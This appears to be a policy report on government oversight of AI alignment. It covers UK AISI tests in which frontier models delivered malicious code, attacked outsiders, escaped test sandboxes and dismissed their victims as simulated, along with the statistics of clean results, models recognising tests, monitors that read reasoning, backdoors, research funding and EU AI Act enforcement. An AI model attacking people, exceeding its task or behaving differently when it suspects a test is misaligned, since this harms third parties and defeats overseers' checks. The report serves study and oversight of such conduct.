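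Across all ten models, 42% of the replays ended with the model continuing the attack. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. The exception, Opus 5.5, never attacked. The gap between what the models said and what they did depended partly on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear only in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

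These findings matter for monitoring because many monitors read a model's reasoning. If the model reasons that the victim is imaginary, the monitor may accept that claim. Anthropic concluded that its after-the-fact monitor would probably have missed another of the company's incidents for this reason.

Models also sometimes conclude that real work is a simulation. OpenAI found such reasoning in 0.76% of its internal use of one model. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators count bad conduct as important evidence even when the model says it is in a simulation. This seems right, since a model that can reach that conclusion during a test can also reach it during real work.

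### Eight models in 100 scenarios

All the replays started from one situation, which Mythos 5 had created. To find out how common the behaviour was, Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through the 100 scenarios first used for GPT-6 Astra. The OpenAI models' rates were close to the earlier ones.

| Model | Runs | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason it gave when it held back |
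|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

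The rates should be read together with the last column. GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both have a rate of zero, but GPT-5.5 refrained mostly because it expected the attack to fail. It might attack if the task were easier or the model were more skilled. The rate for Opus 4.8 is probably too low, because it ran out of room for its reasoning in 153 of its 200 runs.

The newer Anthropic models did far better than Mythos 5. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that UK AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the reason is better training or greater awareness of being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment, because the newer models suspected much more often that they were being tested for alignment.

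Both explanations could be true, because a model that has learned to respect limits may also have learned to recognise tests of them. But the explanations predict different behaviour in real use, and the figures in the table aren't enough to tell them apart.

### What a clean result can prove

Even without evaluation awareness, a test with no bad conduct leaves room for a fairly high rate of it. Suppose a model misbehaves with probability *p* in each run, and the runs are independent. The chance that *n* runs are all clean is (1 − *p*)^*n*. With 95% confidence, testers can rule out any *p* that would make this chance smaller than 5%. The largest rate they cannot rule out is the solution of

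(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05,

which is *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or approximately 3/*n* when *n* is large. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

After 1,000 test runs with no bad acts, the true rate of bad acts could still be as high as 3 in 1,000. If a company's agents did a million similar tasks in a year, they could commit 3,000 bad acts. Lowering that upper limit to one in a million would take 3 million clean runs. At $10 a run, these would cost $30 million, more than a third of UK AISI's annual budget.

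The 300 clean runs of Opus 5.5 give a limit of 1%, and the 500 of GPT-5.5 give 0.6%. Both limits are too low, because the runs were repeats of only 100 scenarios. If a model always behaved the same way in a given scenario, repeating it would add no information, and the limit for either model would be 3%. The correct limit for each model lies between these figures, so testers with a fixed budget should usually write more scenarios instead of repeating the ones they have.

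A clean result in a small test is weak evidence that a model is safe. In July 2026, the five models other than Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol took no unauthorised action in 44 runs between them. If UK AISI divided those runs evenly, each model had about nine, and nine clean runs are compatible with a true rate of unauthorised action as high as 28%. The incident therefore does not show that those five models were safe.

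The runs that month also weren't independent, for a more unusual reason. Some agents found and used what others had left on the internet, so one bad run could lead to another. Mythos 5 had nine bad runs out of 43, a rate of 21%. The usual calculation gives a range of about 11% to 35%, but the real uncertainty is wider because that calculation assumes independent runs.

The limit applies only to situations like those in the test. GPT-5.5 never delivered an attack in its 500 runs, but it often continued one in the replays, which began with an attack already under way. The replays used a looser definition of attacking, but the contrast still shows that finding no attacks in one setting guarantees little about another.

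Searching records of a model's past work can uncover events too rare to show up reliably in tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 records in which Claude models might have had internet access during hacking tests. The search found three break-ins to real systems. At that rate, a test of 1,000 runs would have had about a 2% chance of containing one. The search missed a group of records that included a fourth case, so Anthropic extended it to 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. A public institute cannot run such a search alone, because the developer holds the records.

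UK AISI wants better methods of searching for failures, since a good search can find in a few hundred runs what random sampling would miss in a million. However, the failure rate from such a search no longer describes ordinary use. For example, the ten worst scenarios for GPT-6 Astra produced deliveries in 52% of runs, compared with 29% overall.

### Evaluation awareness

The 3/*n* limit applies to real use only if a model behaves the same way there as in tests, and evaluation awareness makes that doubtful. Suppose a model recognises 90% of tests and always behaves well when it does. Of 1,000 clean runs, only the 100 it didn't recognise show how it behaves when it believes nobody is testing it. The limit for that behaviour is then 3% instead of 0.3%. If the model recognises every test, clean runs can't set a limit, however many there are.

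Testers could correct for this if they knew how often a model recognised a test, but they have only rough measures. Mythos 5 mentioned that it might be in an alignment test in 2% of runs. When the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified an alignment test 45% of the time. The 2% figure misses suspicions that the model did not write down, while the 45% figure may include suspicions that only the question prompted.

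A model may attack more freely if it thinks its victims are imaginary, though it may restrain itself if it thinks someone is judging its conduct. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that the responses to its commands were fabricated, which was true, so its 32% attack rate may overstate how often it would attack on a real network. GPT-5.6 Sol said the same in 24% of runs, and the other six models did so in fewer than 10%.

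This does not excuse GPT-6 Astra, which often described the same target as real at one point and simulated at another, and sometimes attacked targets it had called probably real. Some of its evidence was also wrong. In one run, it decided that a string of characters was fake because it was one character too short, but the length was correct. Attacking outsiders also broke its instructions, whether or not those outsiders were real.

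Making tests more realistic helps, but models are good at noticing small clues. In April 2026 UK AISI put an open-source agent in a sealed environment on its research platform and tried to hide the location from the agent. The agent still identified the institute by name and worked out who one of its human operators was. A frontier model in a formal test could presumably do the same, and a model that knows it is on UK AISI's computers has little reason to think it is doing ordinary work.

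A minister who receives a clean alignment result should ask how often the model suspected it was being tested, and how the testers determined this. Without that information, the minister can't infer much from the number of clean runs about how the model will behave in real use. Bad results are more robust, because if a model misbehaves even when it suspects a test, its suspicion can't explain the problem away.

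### What UK AISI changed

After the July incident, UK AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests and promised three changes before it resumed them. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reported on 1 October that it had made all three and could restart most of its testing:

- Testers now have to justify internet access for each hacking test, and network controls limit what an agent can reach.
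- Monitors watch a test as it runs and can flag or block actions outside the task.
- Test designers assume that a capable model may exceed its instructions. They limit the possible damage in advance and check that the intended solution works.

The institute also looked for earlier cases it might have missed. By August it had scanned about 40,000 records of past tests, containing nearly four million messages, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. OpenAI said it would review how outside organisations test its models, including their requests for internet access.

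These are sensible changes, and the monitoring should have been in place already. UK AISI had relied on alignment training that nobody had shown to be sufficient. Any institute that runs such tests should assume that the model may be misaligned, since the tests are partly meant to find out whether it is.

Tighter controls do make tests less realistic, which is a drawback for alignment research. The July runs gave unusually strong evidence because they involved real people and websites. An agent that can reach only a short list of approved sites will more easily tell that it is being tested. UK AISI had to accept this loss of realism because a public body cannot put strangers at risk to get better data. It now relies more on simulations, so it needs to make them hard to recognise.

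### Other national institutes

No other national institute appears to have published a frontier-model alignment evaluation like UK AISI's. CAISI's closest work is on agents that cheat in capability tests instead of doing the task their testers intended. Its 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek's models also tested whether an outsider could hijack an agent by planting instructions, but that measures resistance to attackers rather than how the agent behaves when nobody interferes. CAISI may have done other work that it has not published.

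UK AISI's alignment results have had less outside checking than some of its hacking results, which CAISI's own tests supported. No other government has rerun the 100 scenarios. Anthropic's separate analysis of the July incident is useful, but the company was judging its own model.

An institute with a small budget could still do some of this work. Petri is open source, and an institute can test downloadable models without an agreement with the developer. Testers can run these models without outside filters and read their full reasoning. Such tests would show whether another team, with its own scenarios and graders, gets results like UK AISI's, though they would not cover the most capable models.

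## Paying for and doing alignment research

UK AISI's Alignment Project is the main government-led fund for research into how to train models that do not misbehave. It chose 60 projects from more than 800 applications, and the awards now total over £27 million, according to its website. UK AISI has since dropped its plan for a second round in 2026. Its chief scientist and several of its alignment researchers left that year to found a non-profit, which soon received a $160 million grant from a single charity.

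### In-house teams, open grants and directed programmes

A public research programme has to choose problems, find partners to share the cost, select proposals, supply money and computing power, and judge the results. A government can assign the research to its own staff, invite outsiders to apply for grants, or appoint a manager who directs outside teams towards one goal.

An in-house team can start on an idea the same week, and may get to study models that university researchers never see. It also gives an institute people who can recognise a good proposal. But such teams are small, and another employer can hire away most of a team at once.

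Open grants reach people who would never join a government department. But the funder can only choose among the proposals it receives, and may wait a year or more for results.

In a directed programme, the manager starts with a theory of how to solve the problem and commissions each team to supply a part of the solution. This works well when somebody already knows how to divide up the problem. If the theory is wrong, most of the money will be wasted.

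The Alignment Project, an open grant fund, relied heavily on UK AISI's own staff. The institute's alignment researchers ran the fund, and its experts helped shortlisted applicants improve their proposals.

### The research agenda

The fund supports work on the two goals in UK AISI's *Our priority research areas*. One is to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even if they try, and the other is to design systems that do not try. The agenda sorts its questions by academic discipline, so a psychologist or mathematician who knows little about AI safety can find a question written in familiar terms.

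The first comes from learning theory, the mathematics of how systems learn from examples. Training covers a limited set of situations, and infinitely many patterns of behaviour fit them equally well. If honest answers always pleased the graders during training, the model may have learned either to be honest or to please graders, and nobody can tell which until the two conflict. What it learns depends on its inductive biases, the leanings that come from its design, data and training algorithm. In *Learning Theory*, UK AISI asks which of these choices favour deception, and whether a model picks up most of its goals during a critical period of training. Good answers would make evaluation awareness less of a problem, because developers could rely less on tests.

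It can also be hard to tell whether pieces of evidence are independent. Suppose an AI system designs a piece of software and gives five arguments that it is safe, each with a 10% chance of being wrong. All five will be wrong in one case in 100,000 if their errors are independent, but in one case in ten if they all rest on the same assumption. The human reviewer sees five arguments either way, and may be far too confident.

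Developers train models partly on people's ratings of the models' answers, but a model may know more about the task than the rater. A rater who cannot tell which of two programs works may prefer the tidier one. Hiring more raters averages out random mistakes but not mistakes they all make. UK AISI's *Cognitive Science* agenda suggests experiments such as weighting ratings by the rater's confidence, letting raters discuss an answer before rating it, or giving them an AI assistant and measuring whether they ignore it or trust it too much. These experiments need volunteers more than a frontier model, so a university can run them.

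### Choosing 60 projects from 800 applications

The fund opened on 30 July 2025 with over £15 million and stopped taking applications six weeks later. By February 2026, OpenAI, Microsoft, Australia's AI Safety Institute and three private funders had joined the original partners, and the total had reached £27 million. According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The government said the winners came from eight countries.

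At the first stage, UK AISI checked each applicant's legal and financial standing. Reviewers then judged a short outline on five criteria: relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use and the strength of the team. The timetable in *How to apply* allowed one week for this, so reviewers would have had to read more than 100 outlines a day. At that speed, they could easily have missed a good but unfamiliar idea.

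About one in eight applicants, 101 in total, were shortlisted for the second stage. Each worked for a few weeks with a research sponsor, an expert who helped improve the plan and budget but could not sit on the panel that assessed the full proposal. A selection board then made the final decisions and funded 59% of the shortlist, or about 7.5% of all applicants.

The winners include economists and physicists as well as computer scientists. Dirk Bergemann of Yale, Stephen Morris of MIT and colleagues are applying the economics of incentives and information to AI, including what a system should remember and forget. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are testing a training algorithm whose results follow a known probability distribution, which could make it easier to predict what kind of model a training run will produce.

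A third award went to LawZero, a non-profit founded by Yoshua Bengio. It is building a system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another, trained to have as little agency as possible, checks them. Bengio also sits on the Alignment Project's advisory board. UK AISI said it would consider conflicts of interest from the first stage, and the advisers' stated role is to guide the fund's direction rather than score proposals. Even so, the fund should publish how it handled LawZero's application.

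The terms suit universities better than small charities because UK AISI normally pays monthly in arrears, after a progress report. A charity with a one-year grant of £450,000 would have to cover about £37,500 a month before being reimbursed. Companies may receive venture capital instead of a grant, in exchange for shares. Recipients own what they invent but must give the Project a free worldwide licence to use it, according to *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025).

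Most projects were meant to last 6 to 24 months, but UK AISI recommended only four to six months for those it funded directly, probably because government departments usually have to spend their money within the financial year. Four to six months may be long enough to run an experiment, but it is very short for developing a new theory.

Each project ends with a report, which the Alignment Project team checks against the agreed outcomes. This shows whether researchers did what they promised, but not whether their work advanced alignment. A funder should also check, a year or two later, whether a developer has changed its training because of the work or other researchers have built on it. A result that rules out a popular approach should also count as a success. Since the default project lasts one year and UK AISI announced the awards in February 2026, few final results are likely before 2027.

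### Whether £27 million was the fund or the awards

If the 60 projects shared the whole £27 million, the average award was £450,000. But in February 2026, £27 million was the size of the whole fund. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* said the money would "now be made available" and promised a second round that summer. *The Alignment Project*, the fund's website, later said instead that the first round awarded over £27 million to over 60 projects.

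The later statement is probably right, since UK AISI knew by then what it had committed. But the £27 million may include computing credits, of which Amazon Web Services offered up to £5 million at the launch. If it does, and recipients took all of the credits, the average cash award was about £367,000.

As late as March 2026, UK AISI expected to take applications for a second round in the summer, but the round never opened. It now says on its website that it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026 but expects to offer further academic grants.

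Nothing with a similar purpose has replaced the fund. UK AISI's *Grants* page lists two older schemes. The Challenge Fund, which opened in March 2025, offers £50,000 to £200,000 for research on AI security more broadly, including cyberattacks and misuse. The Systemic Safety Grants support 20 projects on how society can withstand AI-related failures, and are closed to new applicants. A £700,000 proposal on alignment theory would not fit either scheme.

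### A result from UK AISI's own researchers

UK AISI's alignment team started from safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe. *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases* (Pfau, 2025) describes how the team broke each broad claim into smaller problems that different people could work on at the same time. Much of its work concerned debate, a training method in which two AI systems argue about a question and a human decides which gave the more truthful and useful answer. The hope is that a person who could not answer the question can still judge the argument, because the opposing system will point out any flaw.

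Experiments with human debaters at OpenAI had found a serious weakness in this method. A dishonest debater can present a long argument containing a mistake that is extremely hard to find. The honest opponent knows the conclusion is wrong but cannot show where the argument fails.

In 2025 Geoffrey Irving, then UK AISI's chief scientist, and two Google DeepMind researchers published a possible solution called prover-estimator debate. They used mathematical proof rather than experiments. They modelled the debaters as algorithms with limited computing power and worked out what each would do when neither could gain by changing its strategy.

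One system, the prover, splits its answer into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives each claim a probability of being true rather than arguing back. The prover can then challenge an estimate as too high or too low. The process repeats on the challenged claim until it reaches one that a human can check.

Suppose an argument has 100 steps, one of them is wrong, and neither the prover nor the estimator can find it. The estimator can give every step a 99% chance of being right. If it treats the steps as independent, the whole argument has a 0.99^100 chance of being right, or about 37%. The prover cannot gain by challenging a step, because it cannot identify the wrong one either. The estimator has therefore cast doubt on the conclusion without finding the mistake.

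An estimator could use the same arithmetic against an honest argument. Even if all 100 steps are right, taking 1% off the probability of each brings the total down to 37%, and the prover would struggle to show that each estimate is slightly too low. The result therefore holds only for stable arguments, whose conclusions barely change when the probabilities change slightly. An argument that rests on several independent pieces of evidence can be stable, but one that depends on every step in a long chain usually isn't. This is one reason so much of the research agenda concerns independent evidence.

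For stable arguments, the researchers proved that the prover's claims will be correct most of the time. *Computational Complexity Theory*, UK AISI's agenda, lists the remaining gaps. The proof that a good enough estimator exists relies on an algorithm that could not run on a large problem because its running time grows exponentially. The estimator also needs more computing power than the prover, and most real arguments contain at least one unstable step. When UK AISI wrote the agenda, nobody had tested the method with human participants.

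"Most of the time" also leaves room for harm, because a capable model trying to cause damage may be able to choose which cases are the exceptions. The result makes progress on a known flaw in debate, but it is still far from a method that a developer could use to train a frontier model safely.

### The researchers who left

In June 2026 Irving launched a non-profit, now called Resolution, with two colleagues from UK AISI's alignment team and researchers from Timaeus, an organisation that studies the mathematics of how neural networks learn. More of the UK AISI team joined them. Resolution will be based mainly in Berkeley, California, and aims to have 40 to 80 staff within two years. It plans to pursue several theories at once and to use AI systems to do much of the research, which takes a lot of computing power.

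In July the charity Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, awarded Resolution $160 million. Of this, $108 million is guaranteed and the rest depends on hiring and computing needs, according to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. The process took six weeks from the first conversation. The Alignment Project took almost seven months from its launch to its announcement of awards, but it had to treat 800 applicants fairly rather than judge just one.

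These researchers are still in the field and may well get more done with more money, but UK AISI has lost people who ran its grants and could judge whether a proof was important. That may be why it dropped the second round, although it gave no reason in its notice. The institute still had an alignment team in October, when it advertised for someone to lead work on the risks of AI agents. The job title suggests a more practical focus than Irving's, but one vacancy is weak evidence of a change in direction.

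### Other public funders

Most other government programmes in this area fund research on reliability, meaning whether a system does its job correctly under unusual conditions or attack. A typical project tries to make a vision system work in fog. The table lists the total set aside for each programme or institute, not current annual spending.

| Funder | Main work | Money and status | Alignment or reliability |
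|---|---|---|---|
| ARIA (UK) | Safeguarded AI, on mathematical proofs that an AI system's output is safe | £59 million from 2024. A funding call was open in September 2026 | Both |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | Research grants through the charity CIFAR, and support for the Alignment Project | Part of the institute's C$50 million over five years | Both |
| US National Science Foundation | Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, university grants run with Open Philanthropy | Up to $20 million. The last deadline was in January 2024 | Mainly reliability |
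| DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency | AI Quantified, on predicting when an AI system will work. In the Moment, on matching battlefield decisions to those of trusted people | Began in 2024 and 2022 | Mainly reliability, though In the Moment is close to alignment |
| IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research funder | TrojAI, on finding hidden backdoors in AI models | Began in 2019 | Security, with some use for alignment |
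| European Union | ELSA, a research network on secure and safe AI | About €7.5 million, for three years from 2022 | Mainly reliability |

The clearest example of a directed programme is Safeguarded AI, run by ARIA, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency. In this programme, an AI system has to provide a proof that its plan meets a safety specification, and a simpler program checks the proof. A bad plan should fail the check even if the system is misaligned, so nobody needs to know the system's goals. ARIA's *Funded projects* page describes teams working on formal verification, the branch of computer science that produces such proofs, and on how to use the technology in society.

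The approach should work best where people can state precisely what they want, such as keeping the voltage on a power grid within limits. Deception is much harder to define mathematically. A proof also covers only what its model of the world includes, so a plan could meet the specification and still cause harm that nobody had modelled.

IARPA's TrojAI, which works on detecting backdoors in AI models, shows how security research can help with alignment. A backdoor makes a model behave normally until its input contains a particular trigger. An enemy might plant one, but testers face much the same problem with a misaligned model that behaves well in tests and badly afterwards. Complexity theorists have found that some backdoors may be impossible to detect before the trigger appears, which is why the Alignment Project's agenda includes the question of when a defence is possible.

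### Money from AI companies

OpenAI supplied £5.6 million of the Alignment Project's £27 million, or about 21%. If that total includes Amazon's computing credits, OpenAI and Amazon together may have provided as much as 39%. Microsoft and Anthropic also contributed. Several of these companies build models that UK AISI tests. Critics could reasonably worry that the fund will avoid questions its backers dislike, or that UK AISI will go easier on companies that pay for its programmes.

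OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* replies that its money neither creates a new selection process nor influences the existing one, and only lets the fund support more proposals that experts have already reviewed. It also argues that outside researchers should pursue ideas that do not fit any company's plans, in case today's methods stop working. UK AISI published its agenda months before OpenAI joined, which supports the claim that OpenAI did not influence the choice of problems. The grant does not seem to have made UK AISI more lenient toward OpenAI either. Eight months after the grant was announced, UK AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked outsiders in simulations far more often than the company's earlier models.

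But the fund's rules are looser than OpenAI's promise. UK AISI lets each funder review and score applications by its own criteria, and restrictions on publication depend on the funder. A company could therefore decline to fund a project that might embarrass it, and outsiders would not know. UK AISI could largely solve this by pooling all the money, publishing which funder paid for each project, and guaranteeing every recipient the right to publish.

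The Alignment Project is also linked to companies through its advisers. Zico Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024, but the government's list of advisers gives only his university post. Another adviser, Sydney Levine, works at Google DeepMind. Their expertise is useful, and excluding everyone with ties to a developer would weaken the advisory board, but the project should at least declare those ties.

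ARIA, another of the fund's backers, had a more serious conflict of interest, because the head of a public funder influences far more decisions than a company that pays for a few projects. ARIA's chair, Matt Clifford, resigned in September 2026 over a job at Anthropic. The safeguards meant to manage the conflict lasted five days, according to *Matt Clifford quits ARIA* (Stan, 2026), and members of Parliament wanted to know how the arrangement had been cleared. Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026) reported that the chair of the parliamentary committee said questions remained even after Clifford left. There is no public evidence that the job affected any grant.

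### Public and private spending

The Alignment Project began with £15 million (about $20 million), then a large sum for the field. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimated that Open Philanthropy, the largest charitable funder, had spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight projects the year before.

Charitable funding has since moved well ahead. Resolution alone received $160 million, more than four times the £27 million for the Alignment Project's 60 projects together (about $36 million at the exchange rate OpenAI used for its grant). Coefficient Giving's chief executive called the Resolution grant the charity's biggest yet for technical AI safety, according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026). Another non-profit, FAR.AI, secured over $30 million in 2025, as *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026)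 reports. These sums cover different periods and kinds of work, but that doesn't explain a gap this wide.

AI companies give much less to outside researchers. The AI Safety Fund, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up with several charities in 2023, had just over $10 million in total, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. Companies almost certainly spend far more on alignment internally, but they do not publish the amounts. If one researcher costs $1 million a year in pay and computing, a team of 40 would cost $40 million a year, which is more than the Alignment Project has awarded in total.

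Resolution predicts that charitable funding will grow much further, with money from the OpenAI Foundation and from people who become rich when Anthropic goes public. Much of that money would depend on the value of the companies whose models the research is meant to make safe. Charities would then face the same questions about influence as the Alignment Project, but without scrutiny from a parliamentary committee.

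## Writing and enforcing rules for AI developers

Governments can fund alignment research and test for misalignment without requiring developers to act on the results. Regulators can require this, but no test yet measures alignment well enough for a law to set a passing score. They therefore regulate developers' conduct, requiring them to look for the risk of misalignment, write down how they will limit it, and report failures. The EU has been able to enforce such duties since 2 August 2026. By early December, its AI Office had sent developers at least two rounds of questions but had announced no orders or fines.

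### How a law makes alignment checkable

The EU AI Act sets developers' duties, and a voluntary Code of Practice describes how to meet them. Together they cover six steps, and the developer makes the initial judgement in the first four.

| Step | EU rule | What the developer judges for itself |
|---|---|---|
| Define the models | Extra duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm | How much computing power it used, which it must report within two weeks of passing the threshold |
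| Name the risk | The Code names four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; cyberattack; harmful manipulation | Whether its model poses others |
| Require an assessment and a plan | A safety framework for the company and a report on each model | Which tests to run and how much risk to accept |
| Demand incident reports | A first report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Whether an event was serious |
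| Inspect | The AI Office can demand documents and access to the model | Nothing |
| Punish | Orders, withdrawal from the market and fines | Nothing |

Developers of less capable general-purpose models have lighter duties. They must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

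### The compute threshold

The Act presumes systemic risk if a developer used more than 10^25 operations, meaning single additions or multiplications, to train a model. For a standard model, engineers estimate the total as 6 × *N* × *D*, where *N* is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and *D* is the number of tokens it was trained on. A model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens needs

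6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25

operations, which is just over the threshold.

The computing power used to train a model is a crude guide to its danger, but a developer knows the figure before training starts, and the model cannot lower it by deliberately underperforming. The American framework of June 2026 instead relies on a test of hacking skill, which can be run only once the model exists.

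On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, gave evidence against thresholds of this kind in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He wrote that Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, with under 10^26 operations, and that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high.

This is a serious problem for California's frontier AI law, SB 53, which uses a threshold of 10^26 operations. Its duties for individual models would not apply to most of the models Anthropic released in 2026. The EU's threshold of 10^25 may still cover all of these models, since a model trained with under 10^26 operations can easily have used more than 10^25, but Kaplan's statement is not enough to establish whether it does.

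The EU's margin will not last long. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability about sixfold each year. At that rate, a developer could use 10^25 operations to match a model trained with 10^26 after about 15 months. The largest developers would probably still exceed the threshold because they keep using more compute, but a smaller company could match today's best models while staying below it.

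To address this, the Act lets the Commission designate a model below the threshold because of its capabilities or number of users, and change the threshold without new legislation. A developer whose model is above the threshold can also argue that the model is an exception. But someone has to notice a dangerous small model before the Commission can designate it, and Kaplan's remark about public estimates suggests that outsiders are bad at judging even the compute of well-known models.

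### Loss of control in the Code of Practice

Independent experts drafted the Code, which the Commission published in July 2025. It defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The possible causes it lists include misalignment with human intent, deception, resistance to having goals changed, and power-seeking. The Act's duties refer only to systemic risk, but alignment enters EU law through the Code.

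A developer that signs the safety chapter must divide each risk into levels and decide in advance which levels it will accept. For each new model, it must then work out how loss of control could happen, test what the model can do and what it tends to do, and estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be. The developer must reduce any risk above the accepted level before releasing the model. It must also send the AI Office a report explaining its decision.

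The Code also calls for outside testers, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer cannot find anyone qualified. It suggests giving testers at least 20 business days for most tests and access to a version of the model with the fewest safeguards. The American testing agreements are vague about testing time and access, among other terms.

The Code lets each company decide how much risk is acceptable. One company could accept a 1 in 100 chance of losing control of a model and another only 1 in 10,000, and both could follow the Code. Neither could reliably show that it had met its own limit, because a small number of test runs without a failure can prove very little. Companies would have the same difficulty showing that they had met a legal limit, which is a fair reason for not writing one yet.

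Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the Code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta did not sign, according to Soares's *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (2026). Meta must still obey the Act and find its own way to prove that it does. The Commission has promised to trust signatories more and to send other companies more requests for information, as Christoph explains in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (2026).

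### The Office's powers and the size of a fine

Before August 2026 the Office, like UK AISI, depended on developers' voluntary cooperation. OpenAI offered the Commission access to a new model in spring 2026. But Anthropic declined a meeting about its Mythos model with members of the European Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. A Commission spokesman replied that the EU would secure access "if needed" once its powers took effect, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*.

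The powers that began on 2 August escalate in three stages. Under Article 91 of the Act, the Office can require documents and information. If these are not enough, or if its scientific panel warns of a systemic risk, Article 92 lets the Office test the model or appoint experts to do so, with access to source code if necessary. Under Article 93, the Office can order a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

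During the process, the Office can open a structured dialogue with the company. If the developer offers to fix the problem, the Commission can make that promise legally binding and close the matter. Christoph compares this to EU competition cases, which often end the same way. This could be the most useful of the powers for alignment, because a company could promise, for example, to monitor every agent it tests, while a fine would come too late to prevent the harm.

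The maximum fine is 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). For a developer with a turnover of $50 billion, the maximum is

0.03 × $50 billion = $1.5 billion.

The €15 million figure matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million.

The calculation uses turnover from the previous financial year, which favours fast-growing companies. If turnover has doubled to $100 billion by the time of the decision, a $1.5 billion fine is only 1.5% of it. A developer racing a rival to launch might accept that. Losing the European market would cost far more, so ordering a model's withdrawal is the stronger threat. It is less effective for downloadable models, because the Office could order a company to stop offering one, but nobody could recall the copies already on users' computers.

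### What the Office had done by December 2026

The Office's first test came in July, before it could punish anyone, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, an American platform that hosts AI models. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The Code gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. If Benifei was right, OpenAI either missed that deadline or did not think it applied.

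On 24 August the Office sent its first formal requests for information, with extra questions for developers of models with systemic risk, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It also opened channels for complaints and for whistleblowers at AI companies. The whistleblower channel could be particularly useful for alignment, because staff often see a model misbehave long before outsiders do.

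The Commission toughened its language in September, when a spokesman told developers to "get their house in order" and raised the possibility of recalling models, as quoted in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026). In October the Office sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's break-ins. Both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the Office judged these insufficient, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

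The Office asked the companies to list every case in which a model had breached containment, say whether any had affected the EU, and explain what they had since changed in their risk assessments and safety practices, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026). A public body without legal powers could not have insisted on a full answer.

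Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them that month or in January. The Commission said only that it was still assessing the companies' replies, according to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026). The AI Office has not announced a model evaluation under Article 92, which would be its most effective way to check what developers report.

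#### Staff, experts and contractors

Few people do this work. Soares reported that the Office had 145 staff in July, including 38 working on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. UK AISI had more than 100 technical staff in 2025. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts for the Office, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. Pour Demain, a think tank, recommends at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

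The Office therefore draws on outside experts. In June the Commission appointed 60 of them to a scientific panel for two-year terms (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). The panel can formally alert the Office to a systemic risk, and it contributed questions to the requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. At its November meeting it began planning work on loss of control and other risks. Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, advises the Office on testing.

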